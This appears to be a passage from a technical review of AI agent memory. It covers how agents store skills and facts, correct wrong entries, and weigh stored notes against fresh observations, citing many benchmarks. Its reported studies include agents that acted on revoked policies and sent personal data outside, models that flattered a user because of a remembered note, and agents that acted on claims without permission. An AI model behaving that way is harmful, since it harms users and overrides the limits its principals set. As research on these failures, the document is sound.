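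Skills stored as programs did worse than skills stored as text in a larger comparison that tested them less before saving. *Break It Down, Pass It On* (Feng, Bijoy and colleagues, 2026) compared the two formats with 11 models on office work, data analysis and simulated apps. The software discarded programs that failed to load, but it didn't rerun the task to check whether a program worked. It also wrote skills from unsolved tasks. Skills that covered a whole task lowered average success by 1.2 points as text and 4.1 points as programs. Skills that covered one part of a task raised it by 1.9 points as text and 0.5 points as programs.

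These averages combine results that vary widely between models. On the app tasks, whole-task programs reduced GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 27.3% to 1.0%. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model, improved from 68.3% to 77.5% with programs for parts of tasks, but only to 72.4% with text.

Programs may transfer badly to new tasks. In *Metis* (2026), programs did nearly as well as text on the tasks they came from. On later tasks, their score fell by 22.3 points, to below the score without memory, while the score for text fell by 5.6 points. *Metis* attributes the larger drop to programs that fit one past run too closely. Programs did save more work when they applied, cutting token use by 54% on tasks that every version solved, compared with 38% for text.

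Code sometimes transfers better than text. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), weaker agents did better when given a library of general-purpose helper programs drawn from stronger agents' work, but not when given written strategies drawn from it. The weaker agents apparently understood the strategies but had trouble carrying them out.

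For a shop agent, a reasonable compromise would be to test a new procedure as a program and also keep a written version. The test has to be safe to run, because a program that emails suppliers could place a real order during the test.

### Skills that stop working

A program that passed its test can stop working when its environment changes. ASI learned to sort products on one shopping site by choosing from a drop-down menu. On Target's website, the sorting options open in a sidebar, so the program did not work there. The agent often noticed this and rarely tried to use such programs.

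*Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026) lists eight kinds of change that can break a skill, including moved web addresses, new software versions and new login methods. Many changes don't affect a given skill, so the paper's benchmark also tests whether a monitor raises false alarms.

*Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026), which studies skills for working with software projects, points out that a skill can become outdated without leaving an error log. For example, if a supplier starts listing prices per case instead of per bottle, a shop program could still read the number and calculate the wrong profit. To catch the error, the developer would have to rerun old tests with known answers or have the software check the price unit each time.

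The right skill also becomes harder to find as a library grows. The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) reports that simple retrieval often gets worse once a library holds tens to hundreds of skills. Voyager's search included the right skill among its top five results 96.5% of the time, but this result doesn't show how well the search would work in a much larger library.

*SkillOps* (2026) increased a library from 200 to 2,000 skills while raising the level of damage from 15% to 90%. At the largest size, an agent that checked whether skills fitted together and removed damaged ones succeeded on 80.5% of tasks, more than 31 points above the next-best method. Size and damage increased together, so it is unclear which hurt the other methods more.

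Early mistakes can be especially harmful because new programs often build on old ones, so a fault in a basic skill can affect everything that calls it. *SkillFlow* (2026) found that incorrect early skills could keep lowering performance on later tasks, and that a few well-revised skills worked better than many separate ones.

Testing skills one at a time can also miss conflicts between them. In *When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026), 70 of 72 skills would have passed a test on their own, but every pair interfered when a model had to use both in one call. Those skills were trained into the model's weights, so the result may not apply to skills stored as code, but it is a reason to test them in the combinations an agent will use.

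*Skill-V* (2026) proposes that agents keep testing skills after saving them. It treats each skill as a claim about when a procedure works, and revises the claim when later runs contradict it. The deepslate program would gain its missing condition, that the agent must have a pickaxe, after first failing without one.

### What running a program can't test

Voyager avoided tasks whose results its critic couldn't confirm from the player's status. Its instructions to GPT-4 ruled out building, planting and trading, and gave placing four torches as an example of an unsuitable task. The library therefore contained mainly skills whose results show up in the inventory.

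Much of what a long-running agent stores is facts rather than procedures. If a note gives the location of a chest, the agent can go and look, but finding nothing wouldn't show whether the note was wrong from the start or somebody moved the chest later. If a note records that the owner plans to stop selling energy drinks, no program can confirm it. Running one that follows the note would show only that the program works, so the agent has to ask the owner.

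Programs can also contain facts, such as a supplier's address or the assumption that goods arrive on the expected date. Storing such facts separately makes them easier to correct. *Bian Que* (2026) describes this approach in a system for running online services. The system revises a skill when an error comes from a poor search or faulty reasoning, but corrects only the stored fact when that fact is wrong.

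Past events are the hardest to check, because the agent can't run them again. On day 40, a program could confirm that the goods from order 14 are in the storeroom, but not when they arrived. To learn that, the agent would need a record made at the time, such as the error message from the failed restock.

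## Whether to append, overwrite or retire an entry when correcting it

Suppose the shop agent's memory contains the entry "order 14 arrived on day 30", but the agent sees the goods arrive on day 31. It can add a new entry beside the old one, overwrite the old one, mark the old one as replaced but keep it, or keep both dates with a probability for each.

Corrections can be wrong too. On day 40 the agent might reread the supplier's email, mistake the expected date for the delivery date again, and change the record back to day 30.

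| Method | After the right correction (day 31) | After the wrong correction (day 40) |
|---|---|---|
| Add | Both dates | "Day 30" twice, "day 31" once |
| Overwrite | Day 31 only | Day 30 only |
| Mark as replaced | Day 31 current, day 30 marked | Day 30 current, day 31 marked |
| Keep rivals with probabilities | Both, with day 31 ahead | Both, with day 30 ahead |

After day 40 the wrong date has the upper hand in all four stores, but only the overwritten one has lost the right date.

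### Old and new values side by side

*StaleBench* measures how much old values reduce a model's accuracy when they remain in search results. The model uses the top five results to answer questions about real facts that have changed, such as which team a cyclist rides for. One comparison used two versions of the store, one with the old values removed and one that kept them. Both returned the same first result for all 468 questions, and it was nearly always current, but the second version also returned old values lower in the results. Qwen2.5-14B answered 98.3% of the questions correctly without the old values and 32.7% with them. For GLM-4.6, the figures were 97.9% and 68.4%.

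Showing the year beside each entry almost closed the gap between scores with and without the old values. Qwen then scored 98.3% in both cases, and GLM scored 97.2% without the old values and 95.7% with them. An append-only store should therefore show the agent each entry's date. But a date only shows which entry is newer, and after day 40 the newest entry about order 14 is the wrong one. StaleBench leaves out corrections that identify an earlier statement as wrong, so its results apply more to stale entries than to false ones.

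Even when the text says which value is current, including the old value can make a small model less accurate. In *When Old Facts Return*, Yadav (2026) asked a 7-billion-parameter model about 130 values that had changed in software projects. It answered 95.4% correctly when it saw only the current value, but 84.6% when the text gave both the old and new values in the form "was A; is now B".

The difficulty grows with the number of corrections. In *Memory of Memory*, Qin and Lu (2026) gave a small model statements about household objects that had moved one, two, four or eight times, and asked where one of them was now. When the model read the ten statements closest to the question, its accuracy was 100% after one move, 72.9% after two, 42.9% after four and 25.0% after eight. Numbering the statements by arrival raised accuracy after eight moves to 64.3%. The model scored 94.3% when it saw only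 the right object's moves, in the right order. Qin and Lu's system, P-Mem, updates one current value as each statement arrives, and its accuracy stayed at 100% throughout.

They also compared stores on FactConsolidation, a test in which later statements replace earlier ones. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for streams of 6,000 and 262,000 tokens.

| Store | One fact, short stream | One fact, long stream | Several linked facts, short stream | Several linked facts, long stream |
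|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mem0, which edits its entries | 36 | 30 | 5 | 2 |
| Raw facts | 71 | 86 | 17 | 9 |
| Raw facts with order numbers | 94 | 90 | 14 | 8 |
| P-Mem | 95 | 88 | 41 | 11 |

Adding order numbers let the plain store match P-Mem on questions about one fact. When a question linked several facts, P-Mem did much better on the short stream, because the model didn't have to work out the current value at every step. Each cell covers 100 questions, so gaps of less than about 10 points mean little.

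Mem0's low scores are weak evidence against overwriting. In another of Qin and Lu's tests, Mem0 accepted only 12 of 140 updates, so it often failed to overwrite anything. The test also treats the latest statement as correct, so it can't penalise a store for accepting a wrong correction.

### Finding the entry to overwrite

An overwriting store has to identify which old entry a correction refers to. When StaleBench's statements always used full names, a store that matched names exactly returned a current value first for 97.2% of questions. When later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard", the figure fell to 16.9%. Matching similar spellings instead gave 71.4%.

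Deng and Sinchaisri (2026), in *Stale, Misattributed, or Late*, deliberately introduced matching errors into a memory store. When the store missed 20% of true matches, 37.0% of prompts contained an outdated value. When it had a 20% false-match rate, 22.5% of questions lost their current value. The store moved displaced values into a history, but an overwriting store would have destroyed them. False matches are also harder to notice because they leave no conflicting values in the results.

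StaleBench used 150 facts to test several ways of editing a store. The next table shows how often the top five results contained both an old value and the current one, and how often Qwen then answered correctly.

| Write method | Old and current values together | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 97.3% | 57.3% |
| Mem0, newer release | 94.7% | 62.7% |
| Mem0, older release | 59.3% | 72.0% |
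| LangMem, edited by Qwen | 17.3% | 83.3% |
| LangMem, edited by GLM-4.6 | 75.3% | 61.3% |
| ERASE, edited by Qwen | 10.0% | 86.7% |
| ERASE, edited by GLM-4.6 | 6.0% | 98.0% |

The older Mem0 release had a step that chose between adding an entry and updating one, but it sometimes changed an entry's label and left the outdated text in place. The newer release removed this step.

The software library LangMem uses a model to update memory entries in place. When that model was GLM-4.6, it tended to merge the old and new values into a short chronology, so the old value still appeared when the entry was read. The smaller model left fewer old values in memory.

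ERASE edits more aggressively. For each new statement, it retrieves the five closest entries and has a model keep, rewrite or delete each one. With GLM-4.6, it gave the best result in the table, but with Qwen it deleted facts about people and organisations that the new statement didn't mention. For 20 of the 150 facts, no version appeared in the results afterwards. In the same way, a shop's agent that records that order 14 came on day 31 could delete a correct note about order 15.

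These comparisons are small, and the ERASE figures come from a reimplementation of the published method. But they show why a model that can delete entries needs a way to restore them.

### Undoing a wrong correction

Qin and Lu directly tested whether an agent could recover from a wrong update. A first statement gave an object's location, and the wrong update then gave a different one. A later statement called the update an error but did not repeat the original location, so the agent could answer correctly only if that location was still somewhere in the store. The table covers only cases in which the store had accepted the wrong update.

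| Store | Recovered at once | Recovered after 32 unrelated events |
|---|---|---|
| P-Mem, old values kept | 100% | 100% |
| P-Mem, old values deleted | 0% | 0% |
| Raw statements | 97.9% | 92.0% |
| Graphiti | 0% | 0% |

P-Mem links every new value to the one it replaced. When a statement withdraws the current value, the software follows the link back and restores the previous one. If somebody tells the shop agent that its day-40 correction was a mistake, the day-31 value becomes current again, even if the message doesn't mention day 31. Two withdrawals in a row go back two steps.

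The scores of 100% and 0% follow almost directly from the design, since no software can restore what it has deleted. Graphiti's result is more informative. Graphiti is an open-source system that stores facts as links in a graph and records when each was valid. It still had the original location in every case, marked as no longer valid, but it had no operation for making it valid again. Keeping old values is therefore not enough for an undo. (Graphiti accepted only 16 of the 140 wrong updates in the longer test, so its second figure rests on few cases.)

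The raw statements did well here, and they also keep updates that fact extraction can miss. When Qin and Lu tested P-Mem's store of current values on long, naturally worded conversations, the agent answered 52.6% of questions about changed facts correctly, compared with 69.2% when it retrieved the original messages. P-Mem had missed updates that people mentioned only in passing. Using a larger model to extract facts raised its score to 61.5%, still below the score with the original messages. A store of current values works best when the agent also keeps the messages it came from.

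A store also needs different marks for outdated entries and wrong ones. P-Mem distinguishes superseded values from values that were wrong, and *Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) separates superseded, retracted and expired records. The difference matters for questions about the past. If the owner asks where order 14 was on the morning of day 30, the stale entry "on its way" gives the right answer, while the false entry "arrived" gives a wrong one. If the store marks both only as "old", the agent has no basis for choosing between them.

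### Retired entries that the agent still reads

Marking an entry as retired helps only if the mark affects what the agent reads. In StaleBench, Graphiti correctly retired the old value in 157 of 179 updates, but its default search ignored the marks. A model reading the search results answered 59.3% of questions correctly, hardly more than with a store that retired nothing. When the researcher put valid entries first, accuracy rose to 89.3%.

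Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026), in *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, tested how a replaced policy affects an agent's actions. They gave five memory systems an old policy and a new one that replaced it. The old policy always permitted something harmful, such as sending personal data to outside companies, and the new one forbade it. Nine models then had to choose an action after an ordinary search of the store.

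Graphiti returned the old policy by default even when it was stored as already revoked, and ranked it above its replacement in all nine scenarios. Mem0 did the same only when its standard filter for expired entries was switched off. In both cases the models received the text of the policies without the marks showing that the old one was revoked, and they took the harmful action in 43.1% of 1,620 trials. Restricting the search to valid entries reduced this to zero.

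Telling the models to disregard outdated facts reduced the rate of harmful actions only to 37.2%, because nothing in the text showed which policy was outdated. Rates for individual models ranged from 15.0% to 60.0%, and the most capable models did not clearly do better. The rate varied more between scenarios than between models. Models took the harmful action in 81.0% of trials where their instructions contained no rule against it and in 12.9% where they contained one, although the two groups of scenarios also differed in other ways.

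Mem0's standard filter withheld entries already marked as expired, so for such entries the study's abstract goes too far in concluding that no system enforces revocation by default. The conclusion fits better when a system has to mark the entries itself. After reading ordinary text announcing the change of policy, Graphiti marked the old policy as revoked in four of nine scenarios, while Mem0, LangMem and a fourth system, cognee, did so in none. Zep, which uses Graphiti's engine, did so in six, but it returned entries without their status, so an application could not use the status to filter them.

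Shen and colleagues built a guard that checks search results before the agent sees them. If the results include a status, the guard removes revoked entries. Otherwise, it looks for contradictory entries and withholds the older one. An early version used the order of the search results to guess which was older. On a system without dates, it withheld the current policy and kept the revoked one, so the rate of harmful actions rose from 0% to 100%. The final version keeps both entries and reports the conflict when it can't establish their ages. On Zep, this reduced harmful actions only slightly, from 364 to 315 in 810 trials.

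### When an old value returns

A retired value can also become current again because the agent reads its source again, as it does with the supplier's email on day 40. Yadav tested this by giving the memory 130 old values (A), then the 130 values that replaced them (B), and then all the old statements again, word for word. B was still correct after the third step because nothing in the world had changed. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

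| Memory | After A, B | After A, B, A |
|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning, nothing retired | 61.5 | 53.1 |
| Newest statements first | 50.8 | 6.9 |
| Old values retired | 98.5 | 10.8 |
| Old values retired and never restored | Not reported | 97.7 |

The store that retired old values went from nearly perfect to much worse than a store that retired nothing, because it treated each repeated statement as a new change and retired the correct value.

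The last row adds a guard that prevents a retired value from becoming current again just because the agent has read it again. This would stop the mistake on day 40, but it would also block a real return to an earlier value. Suppose a supplier raises its price from $1.00 to $1.20 a bottle, and the agent then reads "$1.00" again. The price is still $1.20 if the agent has opened last month's price list, but it is $1.00 if the supplier has reversed the increase.

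A rule that receives only the values and their order can't handle both cases. The sequence is the same in both, so the rule must give the same answer, which is wrong in one of them. A better model doesn't help, because the missing information isn't in the input. The store needs information about where the statement came from, such as a price list dated last month or an email sent this morning. That information has to be reliable, since an old document can be labeled as the latest version.

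Yadav did not measure how often the guard blocks real changes. He tested it only after seeing the failure, and on the same 130 facts. Models from the same family answered the questions and judged the answers, and Yadav has a commercial interest in the memory system. The proof doesn't depend on any of this, but the 97.7% comes from a test in which no fact legitimately returned to an old value.

### Rival values with probabilities

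The other methods either keep one value current at a time or leave the reader to choose. BeliefMem, described in *Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), keeps several possible conclusions and gives each a score between 0 and 1. In the paper's example, a web service times out, and most memories would record that it has failed. BeliefMem also keeps the possibility that the service is temporarily limiting requests, so the agent has a reason to try again.

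A new conclusion starts with a score between 0.7 and 0.9. When another observation supports it, the score changes by a rule known as noisy-OR:

*p*(new) = min(1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ), 0.99)

Here *p* is the old score and Δ is a language model's estimate of the strength of the new evidence. If we read both as probabilities, 1 − *p* is the chance that the earlier evidence was misleading, and 1 − Δ is the chance that the new evidence is misleading. The product (1 − *p*)(1 − Δ) is then the chance that both are misleading, provided that their errors are independent.

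Suppose the supplier's email gives "order 14 arrived on day 30" a score of 0.7, and a text message from the delivery driver supports it with a strength of 0.7. The new score is

1 − (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.91

The formula gives too high a score if the driver's message is replaced with the agent's own instruction to its helper, "restock from order 14". A model that extracts evidence from the log could easily read the instruction as a sign that the goods are there, also with a strength of 0.7, and the formula would again give 0.91. But the agent sent the instruction only because it believed the email. If the email is misleading, the instruction is too, so the chance that both are misleading is still 0.3 and the score should stay at 0.7. Two more messages of this kind would raise the score to the limit of 0.99 without anybody having looked in the storeroom.

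The same applies if the agent tells the owner that order 14 has arrived and the owner later mentions the delivery. The owner's remark comes from outside the agent but has the same origin. The formula has no term for this. A developer could record which entries the agent had in view when it acted, and give no weight to evidence that only repeats them.

Some of what follows from a mistaken action is still useful evidence. The error message after the failed restock is good evidence because the storeroom was empty regardless of what the agent believed. An observation should count as new if it could have come out differently had the belief been false.

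In BeliefMem, when an observation supports a rival conclusion, the old conclusion's score falls to 0.25, however high it was. On day 31, the delivery would reduce "day 30" from 0.99 to 0.25, and "day 31" might enter at 0.9. Rereading the email on day 40 would raise "day 30" to 1 − (0.75 × 0.3), or about 0.78, and cut "day 31" to 0.25. So by its published rules, BeliefMem would make the same mistake as Yadav's store without the guard, though the agent would still see the right date as an alternative.

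Liao and colleagues tested correction on 102 seriously wrong entries from the ALFWorld household tasks. Each entry received a random mix of accurate and misleading observations. The right conclusion came to outrank the wrong one nearly twice as often in BeliefMem as in a memory that kept a single conclusion. But the researchers had prepared all the observations in advance, so none resulted from an agent acting on a wrong entry. The experiment therefore doesn't test the self-reinforcing errors that BeliefMem was designed to prevent.

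Keeping rival conclusions in memory may matter more than scoring them. In the same household tasks, agents succeeded 59.9% of the time with BeliefMem, 51.8% when they saw the rival conclusions without scores, and 28.7% when the memory kept only the most likely one. The 28.7% figure probably exaggerates the benefit of keeping rival conclusions, since an older memory method without scores reached 54.0%. Liao and colleagues also warn that the scores are not calibrated, so a conclusion scored 0.7 isn't necessarily right 70% of the time.

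P-Mem can mark a value as disputed without scores. Qin and Lu gave it two conflicting reports of an object's location, and later a check that resolved the conflict. Before the check, P-Mem flagged the conflict every time. After it, the agent answered correctly in 97.9% of cases, compared with 57.1% when it had to work out the answer from the raw statements.

### Which method suits which error

For a false entry such as "order 14 arrived on day 30", I would retire the entry, label it as wrong rather than outdated, and link it to its replacement. The replacement should name its source, here the delivery on day 31, so that an old email can't reverse it. This works only if the search leaves out retired entries by default. If the memory product can't do that, the developer has to filter the results before the agent sees them, or overwrite the entry and keep the old text somewhere the search doesn't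 reach.

The agent should also retire a stale entry, recording the dates between which it was true. Here the store should accept a return to an old value more readily, because prices and stock levels do return to earlier values. Overwriting is good enough for a reading that the agent can repeat at any time, such as the number of bottles on a shelf. If the new figure is wrong, the next count will replace it.

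When a rule has lost a condition, the agent should rewrite the rule to include it. If the agent adds "orders must be in before noon" as a separate entry instead, a later search may return only "delivers the next day". The earlier wording can stay in the history in case the condition turns out to be wrong.

When two sources conflict and nobody can settle the question yet, the agent should keep both values, with their sources, and find out which is right before acting on either. For example, a supplier may say that a late order has left the warehouse, while the courier says it never received it. If the agent chooses one account too early, the shop could order the same goods twice or have empty shelves for a week.

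## When a stored note contradicts a fresh observation

Retiring or overwriting an entry helps only after a person or the agent notices that the entry is wrong. On the evening of day 30, the shop agent has a note that order 14 has arrived, but it looks in the storeroom and finds nothing. What it writes next depends on whether it trusts the note or what it just saw.

### Three kinds of conflict

A note can contradict what the model learned in training. In the Pokémon runs, Claude had instructions to trust its notes over its training when the two conflicted. Training doesn't help with order 14, because no model learned about that delivery.

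Two notes can also contradict each other. The agent can compare their dates and sources, but both notes may be wrong, and neither shows what is in the storeroom now.

When a note contradicts what a tool or the environment now shows, the agent has evidence from outside its memory. If it believes the evidence, it acts correctly immediately and can fix the note itself, so the owner may never learn of the error. If it believes the note, it has to explain the evidence some other way. For example, if the note says a storeroom is stocked and the agent finds it empty, it might blame the helper responsible for stocking it.

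A working agent looks at its environment far more often than anyone audits its memory, so how it resolves this conflict probably determines whether most errors about the present get corrected. If the agent trusted what it saw in the storeroom over its note half the time, and each check were independent, a false note would survive five checks only 3% of the time. But the checks aren't independent, because an agent that has already blamed the helper for one empty shelf will interpret the next one the same way.

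### The Memory Trust Gap

In *The Memory Trust Gap*, Hu and Ramachandran (2026) tested how four sizes of Qwen3 choose between a stored value and a current one. In one of their 300 scenarios, a room booking, the meeting is always in Room B. The model answers with no note, a note giving Room B, an outdated note giving Room A, or both notes.

Half of the scenarios form the Benefit suite, where the model needs its notes because the prompt contains no other evidence. When the only note was outdated, the models followed it 92% to 100% of the time. A model that has to book the user's usual airline, and has one note naming an airline, has no reason to pick another, though Hu and Ramachandran call this over-trust. Letting the smallest and largest models reason before answering didn't lower these rates, which is unsurprising because they had no other evidence to consider.

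In the other half, the Safety suite, the prompt also gives the current value, as if from a calendar tool. Without notes, the models answered at least 98% of these questions correctly, so the note accounts for any substantial drop in accuracy. The researchers started with a plain outdated note and made it more convincing in three steps, for example by making it look more recent. The table shows how often each model followed the note.

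| Model size (parameters) | Plain note | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 19% | 48% | 43% | 63% |
| 1.7 billion | 0% | 43% | 45% | 72% |
| 4 billion | 0% | 9% | 83% | 93% |
| 8 billion | 0% | 2% | 94% | 100% |

The plain note misled only the smallest model. By the last step, the largest model was wrong every time, although the correct value was in the same prompt.

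The researchers wrote 16 versions of each scenario, one for each combination of four changes, to find out which features of the note mattered. The effect of a change is how often the model followed the outdated note in the eight versions with that change, minus how often it did so in the eight versions without it. The next table gives these effects in percentage points.

| Change to the outdated note | 0.6 billion | 1.7 billion | 4 billion | 8 billion |
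|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label marking it as a note removed | +23 | +39 | +30 | +32 |
| Dated newer than the current value, instead of older | +26 | +15 | +52 | +56 |
| Attributed to an official source | +13 | +11 | +12 | +14 |
| Placed first instead of last | +22 | −1 | −14 | −11 |

A newer date had by far the largest effect on the two larger models. A date one day newer was enough, and later dates added little. These models could read the dates correctly, so the effect didn't come from confusion about which item was newer. Keeping the label on the note removed the effect of the newer date. The effect of position may be specific to Qwen3, since placing the note first didn't raise reliance on it in Llama models of any size tested.

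Believing the newer item is usually sensible, so it matters what the date refers to. Suppose the agent finds the storeroom empty at 6 p.m., and a compaction at 11 p.m. copies "order 14 has arrived" into a new summary. If the software dates the claim by the summary, the claim looks five hours newer than the check that contradicts it. The software would avoid this by dating each claim by the observation behind it, in this case the supplier's email.

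Hu and Ramachandran also compared remedies. When the prompt contained both values without labels, accuracy was between 37% and 49%. Adding a source and date to each item raised accuracy to 90% and 95% for the two larger models, but only to 79% and 72% for the two smaller ones. Removing the outdated item raised all four to at least 95%. An instruction to prefer the newest authoritative source had little effect and sometimes lowered accuracy.

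All of these models are small by current standards, and the calendar tool was only a dated line in a fixed prompt. No model called a tool or saw the result of its choice. An agent that goes to Room A and finds nobody there gets a second chance to correct itself, but it could also do worse than these models because its own earlier messages may repeat the error.

### Agents that can see the hole

In *When Memory Lies*, Sun and Zhang (2026) tested this conflict in a game where an agent crosses a frozen lake of 64 squares, some of them holes. The agent has one note per square on whether the ice there is safe. The researchers then change some squares, but at every step the agent also receives a current text listing of the whole lake. The table shows how many games ended in a hole when about 14% of the notes were out of date.

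| Model | No notes | All notes | Notes checked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 28.0% | 74.4% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 30.0% | 49.6% | 31.2% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 8.0% | 12.0% | 10.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 1.6% | 21.6% | 10.0% |

For the last column, the model compared its notes, ten at a time, with the current lake, and the software removed those it flagged as outdated. All four models were good at this when the lake was described in text. So GPT-4o could recognise a bad note when asked to check, even though it often walked into the hole without that prompt. This is a good reason to make the comparison a separate step instead of expecting the agent to notice the conflict during another task.

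The game exaggerates the case against notes, because the notes contained only what the agent could already see. A shop agent needs its notes for things it can't see. GPT-4o is also an old model, and the harm was smaller for the other models. When squares changed during the game instead of before it, GLM-5.1 did slightly better with all its notes than with none.

Checking notes against pictures was much less reliable. When a note said a square was safe, GLM-5.1 flagged the note about as often when the square was safe (5.0%) as when it was a hole (4.5%). Its explanations often described squares that weren't in the picture. An agent that knows its world only through screenshots could keep a false note even when a screenshot contradicts it.

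### Tool-using agents and newer models

*When Does Memory Help?* (Mishra and Mishra, 2026) tested agents with real tools for customer support, computer operations and personal assistance. In the hardest tasks, a fact changed between sessions and the agent had to use the latest value. With a vector store as memory, GPT-4.1 mini retrieved the latest value in 55 episodes but acted on it in only 30 of them. A smaller test with Claude Sonnet 5 reproduced the study's overall pattern. However, by design, no tool could reveal the answer, so the agents were choosing between an old note and a newer one rather than between a note and a fresh observation. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between retrieving updated evidence and acting on it, with the best model scoring 55.2%.

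*MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) covers all three conflicts, but the evidence comes from past conversations, not a live tool. It studies "memory-induced sycophancy", in which an agent sides with a user's remembered belief or preference when it should follow the evidence. On factual questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash was right 74% of the time without memory and 56% to 63% of the time with memory, depending on which of seven memory systems it used.

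In other questions, a remembered preference conflicts with verified facts, such as when the user's favourite laptop has worse specifications than another. Given the whole conversation, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 60% of these correctly and the much smaller Qwen3-8B under 1%. An instruction to use memory only where appropriate raised DeepSeek's score by about 32 points, but lowered it by 13 to 21 points on tasks where the user's preferences were supposed to count. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered its average score by 10 to 28 points, depending on the memory system, so prompting doubt evidently doesn't help much when the agent has nothing new to check.

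Stored notes can also sway frontier models. In *The Memory Trap* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 had to choose the better of two poems, one of them by the user. It chose the user's poem in none of 40 replies without memory, but in 26 of 40 with a note in memory. One of these notes recorded that the user had stopped showing people their knitting after feeling picked apart, and the model chose the user's poem in all four replies with that note.

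Much of the evidence on live agents comes from single cases, in which some agents discarded or revised what they had stored and others kept it. *ScrambleToolBench* (2026) describes Gemini 3.1 Pro clearing its saved list of what each tool did because it suspected that the tools had been reshuffled. In one household task in *AdaMEM* (2026), an agent revised its stored strategy when the game didn't allow an action. In another, the agent searched every cabinet and drawer for a butter knife, found none, and kept its strategy because it thought it hadn't looked everywhere.

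Stored notes can also keep an agent from making a fresh observation. *Experience Rot* (2026) cites a study, ProEvolve, in which agents with records from earlier versions of an environment made fewer tool calls but did not succeed more often, and in several settings succeeded less often. The researchers suspect that the agents relied on old beliefs about which tools existed instead of reading the current list.

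The opposite mistake is to check too much. In one task from *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026), agents had to correct four records on a budget of 17 points. Reading a record used 5 points and writing one used 2 (calculated from the published totals). After an earlier rejection, GPT-5.4 had saved a warning not to assume that old record handles still worked. It read three records first, which left enough points to write only one. Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro had a warning about a single record, read only that one and corrected all four. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 also corrected all four without checking any, though they would have missed a changed handle.

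### Does it matter who wrote the note?

The shop agent wrote the note about order 14 itself, and it might rely on that note more than it would on the same note from its helper. No experiment appears to have tested this. Such an experiment would give a model the same false note twice, once as something the model had written and once as a message from someone else, along with the same contradicting observation each time.

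The closest available test is a control in which Hu and Ramachandran presented the same wrong item as a memory, a document or an earlier message. The smallest model followed it 31% of the time when it was presented as a memory, 62% as a document and 22% as a message. For the largest model, the rates were 3%, 2% and 0%. Memories therefore had no special influence compared with documents, but the label "memory" doesn't indicate who wrote the entry. *Remembered as Brief* (2026) studies notes that models wrote themselves, but it compares chats with and without a certain remark, so it doesn't address the same question.

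### Authority collapse

An agent has to know what a note is based on to weigh it against an observation. The note "The supplier expects order 14 on day 30" is easy to reconcile with an empty storeroom, but if the agent rewrites it as "order 14 arrives on day 30", it seems to contradict what the agent sees. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) calls this kind of loss authority collapse, in which rewriting an experience into memory keeps a claim but drops the limits that its source placed on its use. In the paper's example, a third party's report and the user's own statement are both stored as "The user lives in Seattle", although only the user's statement should allow the agent to update the user's profile.

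Researchers built 350 pairs of histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but it came from the user in one and from a source that couldn't authorise the later action in the other. Seven models turned these histories into memories under seven sets of instructions, most of them adapted from existing memory systems. Authority collapse occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. The exception, GPT-5.5 with one set of Mem0 instructions, saved none of the unauthorised claims.

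Omissions were common everywhere, averaging 74% of the unauthorised claims. The models kept another 8% with their limits and 18% without them, so a claim that survived the rewriting lost its limits about two times in three. When the instructions required the models to keep the claim, 56% of all the claims lost their limits. Also requiring the models to record the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had agreed reduced this to 10%. Zhan and colleagues still place the main weakness in the models, but the size of the drop suggests that developers can prevent much of this loss with better instructions.

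Models then received a ready-made memory and a task that depended on it. The table shows how often they took the action when the original source permitted it and when it didn't.

| What the model saw | Action not permitted | Action permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Claim alone | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Claim with its source in words | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Claim with a permission label | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Claim with both | 2.7% | 53.9% |

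The first row's result was expected, because the claim alone did not distinguish the two cases. Describing the source in words helped surprisingly little. In a full pipeline that assigned the labels automatically, unauthorised actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, while successful permitted actions went from 139 to 140.

These labels concern permission, and a claim can be true without giving the agent permission to act on it. The benchmark therefore ranks the user above the assistant and puts tool output last. An agent checking whether goods have arrived at a shop would need almost the reverse order. It would need to trust a check of the storeroom over the owner's memory and its own earlier message.

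The label should also depend on a claim's source, not its wording. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (Singh, 2026) describes a memory that estimates each statement's reliability from its wording. On a test with contradictory statements, it scored 100, compared with 67 for always accepting the latest statement. But it gave a confidently worded false statement a reliability of 0.96 out of 1, and it could make the same mistake with "Order 14 has arrived", which also contains no word of doubt.

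### Opening the run behind a lesson

Another approach is to keep the evidence behind each lesson and let the agent look it up. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes WikiTrace, which links each lesson to a summary of the run it came from and to the raw trajectory. The agent starts with all the lessons in view. It is instructed to open the earlier run when a lesson lacks detail, comes from a failed run or disagrees with another lesson, or when an action fails.

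The researchers counted how often this happened in three simulated text worlds, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash. The agent opened an earlier run in 22% of attempts at easy tasks and 44% of attempts at hard ones. Among the attempts in which it did, what it read changed its plan 43% of the time:

- In 24%, it revised a lesson.
- In 14%, it added a detail that a lesson had left out.
- In 4%, it found a fact that no lesson covered.

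In about half of cases, the old run only confirmed the agent's plan or went unused. Models assigned these labels by reading the agent's reasoning, so the labels reflect its stated reasons, which may not be what changed its behaviour.

Across eight sets of tasks, the average score was 79.5 without memory, 87.0 with the lessons alone and 90.2 with WikiTrace. The researchers also measured how often an agent with memory failed tasks it usually solved without memory. This fell from 6.5% with the lessons alone to 4.5% with WikiTrace, at 1.17 times the cost per task. Rerunning the agent without memory gave a rate of 9.7%, so many such failures are ordinary variation between runs.

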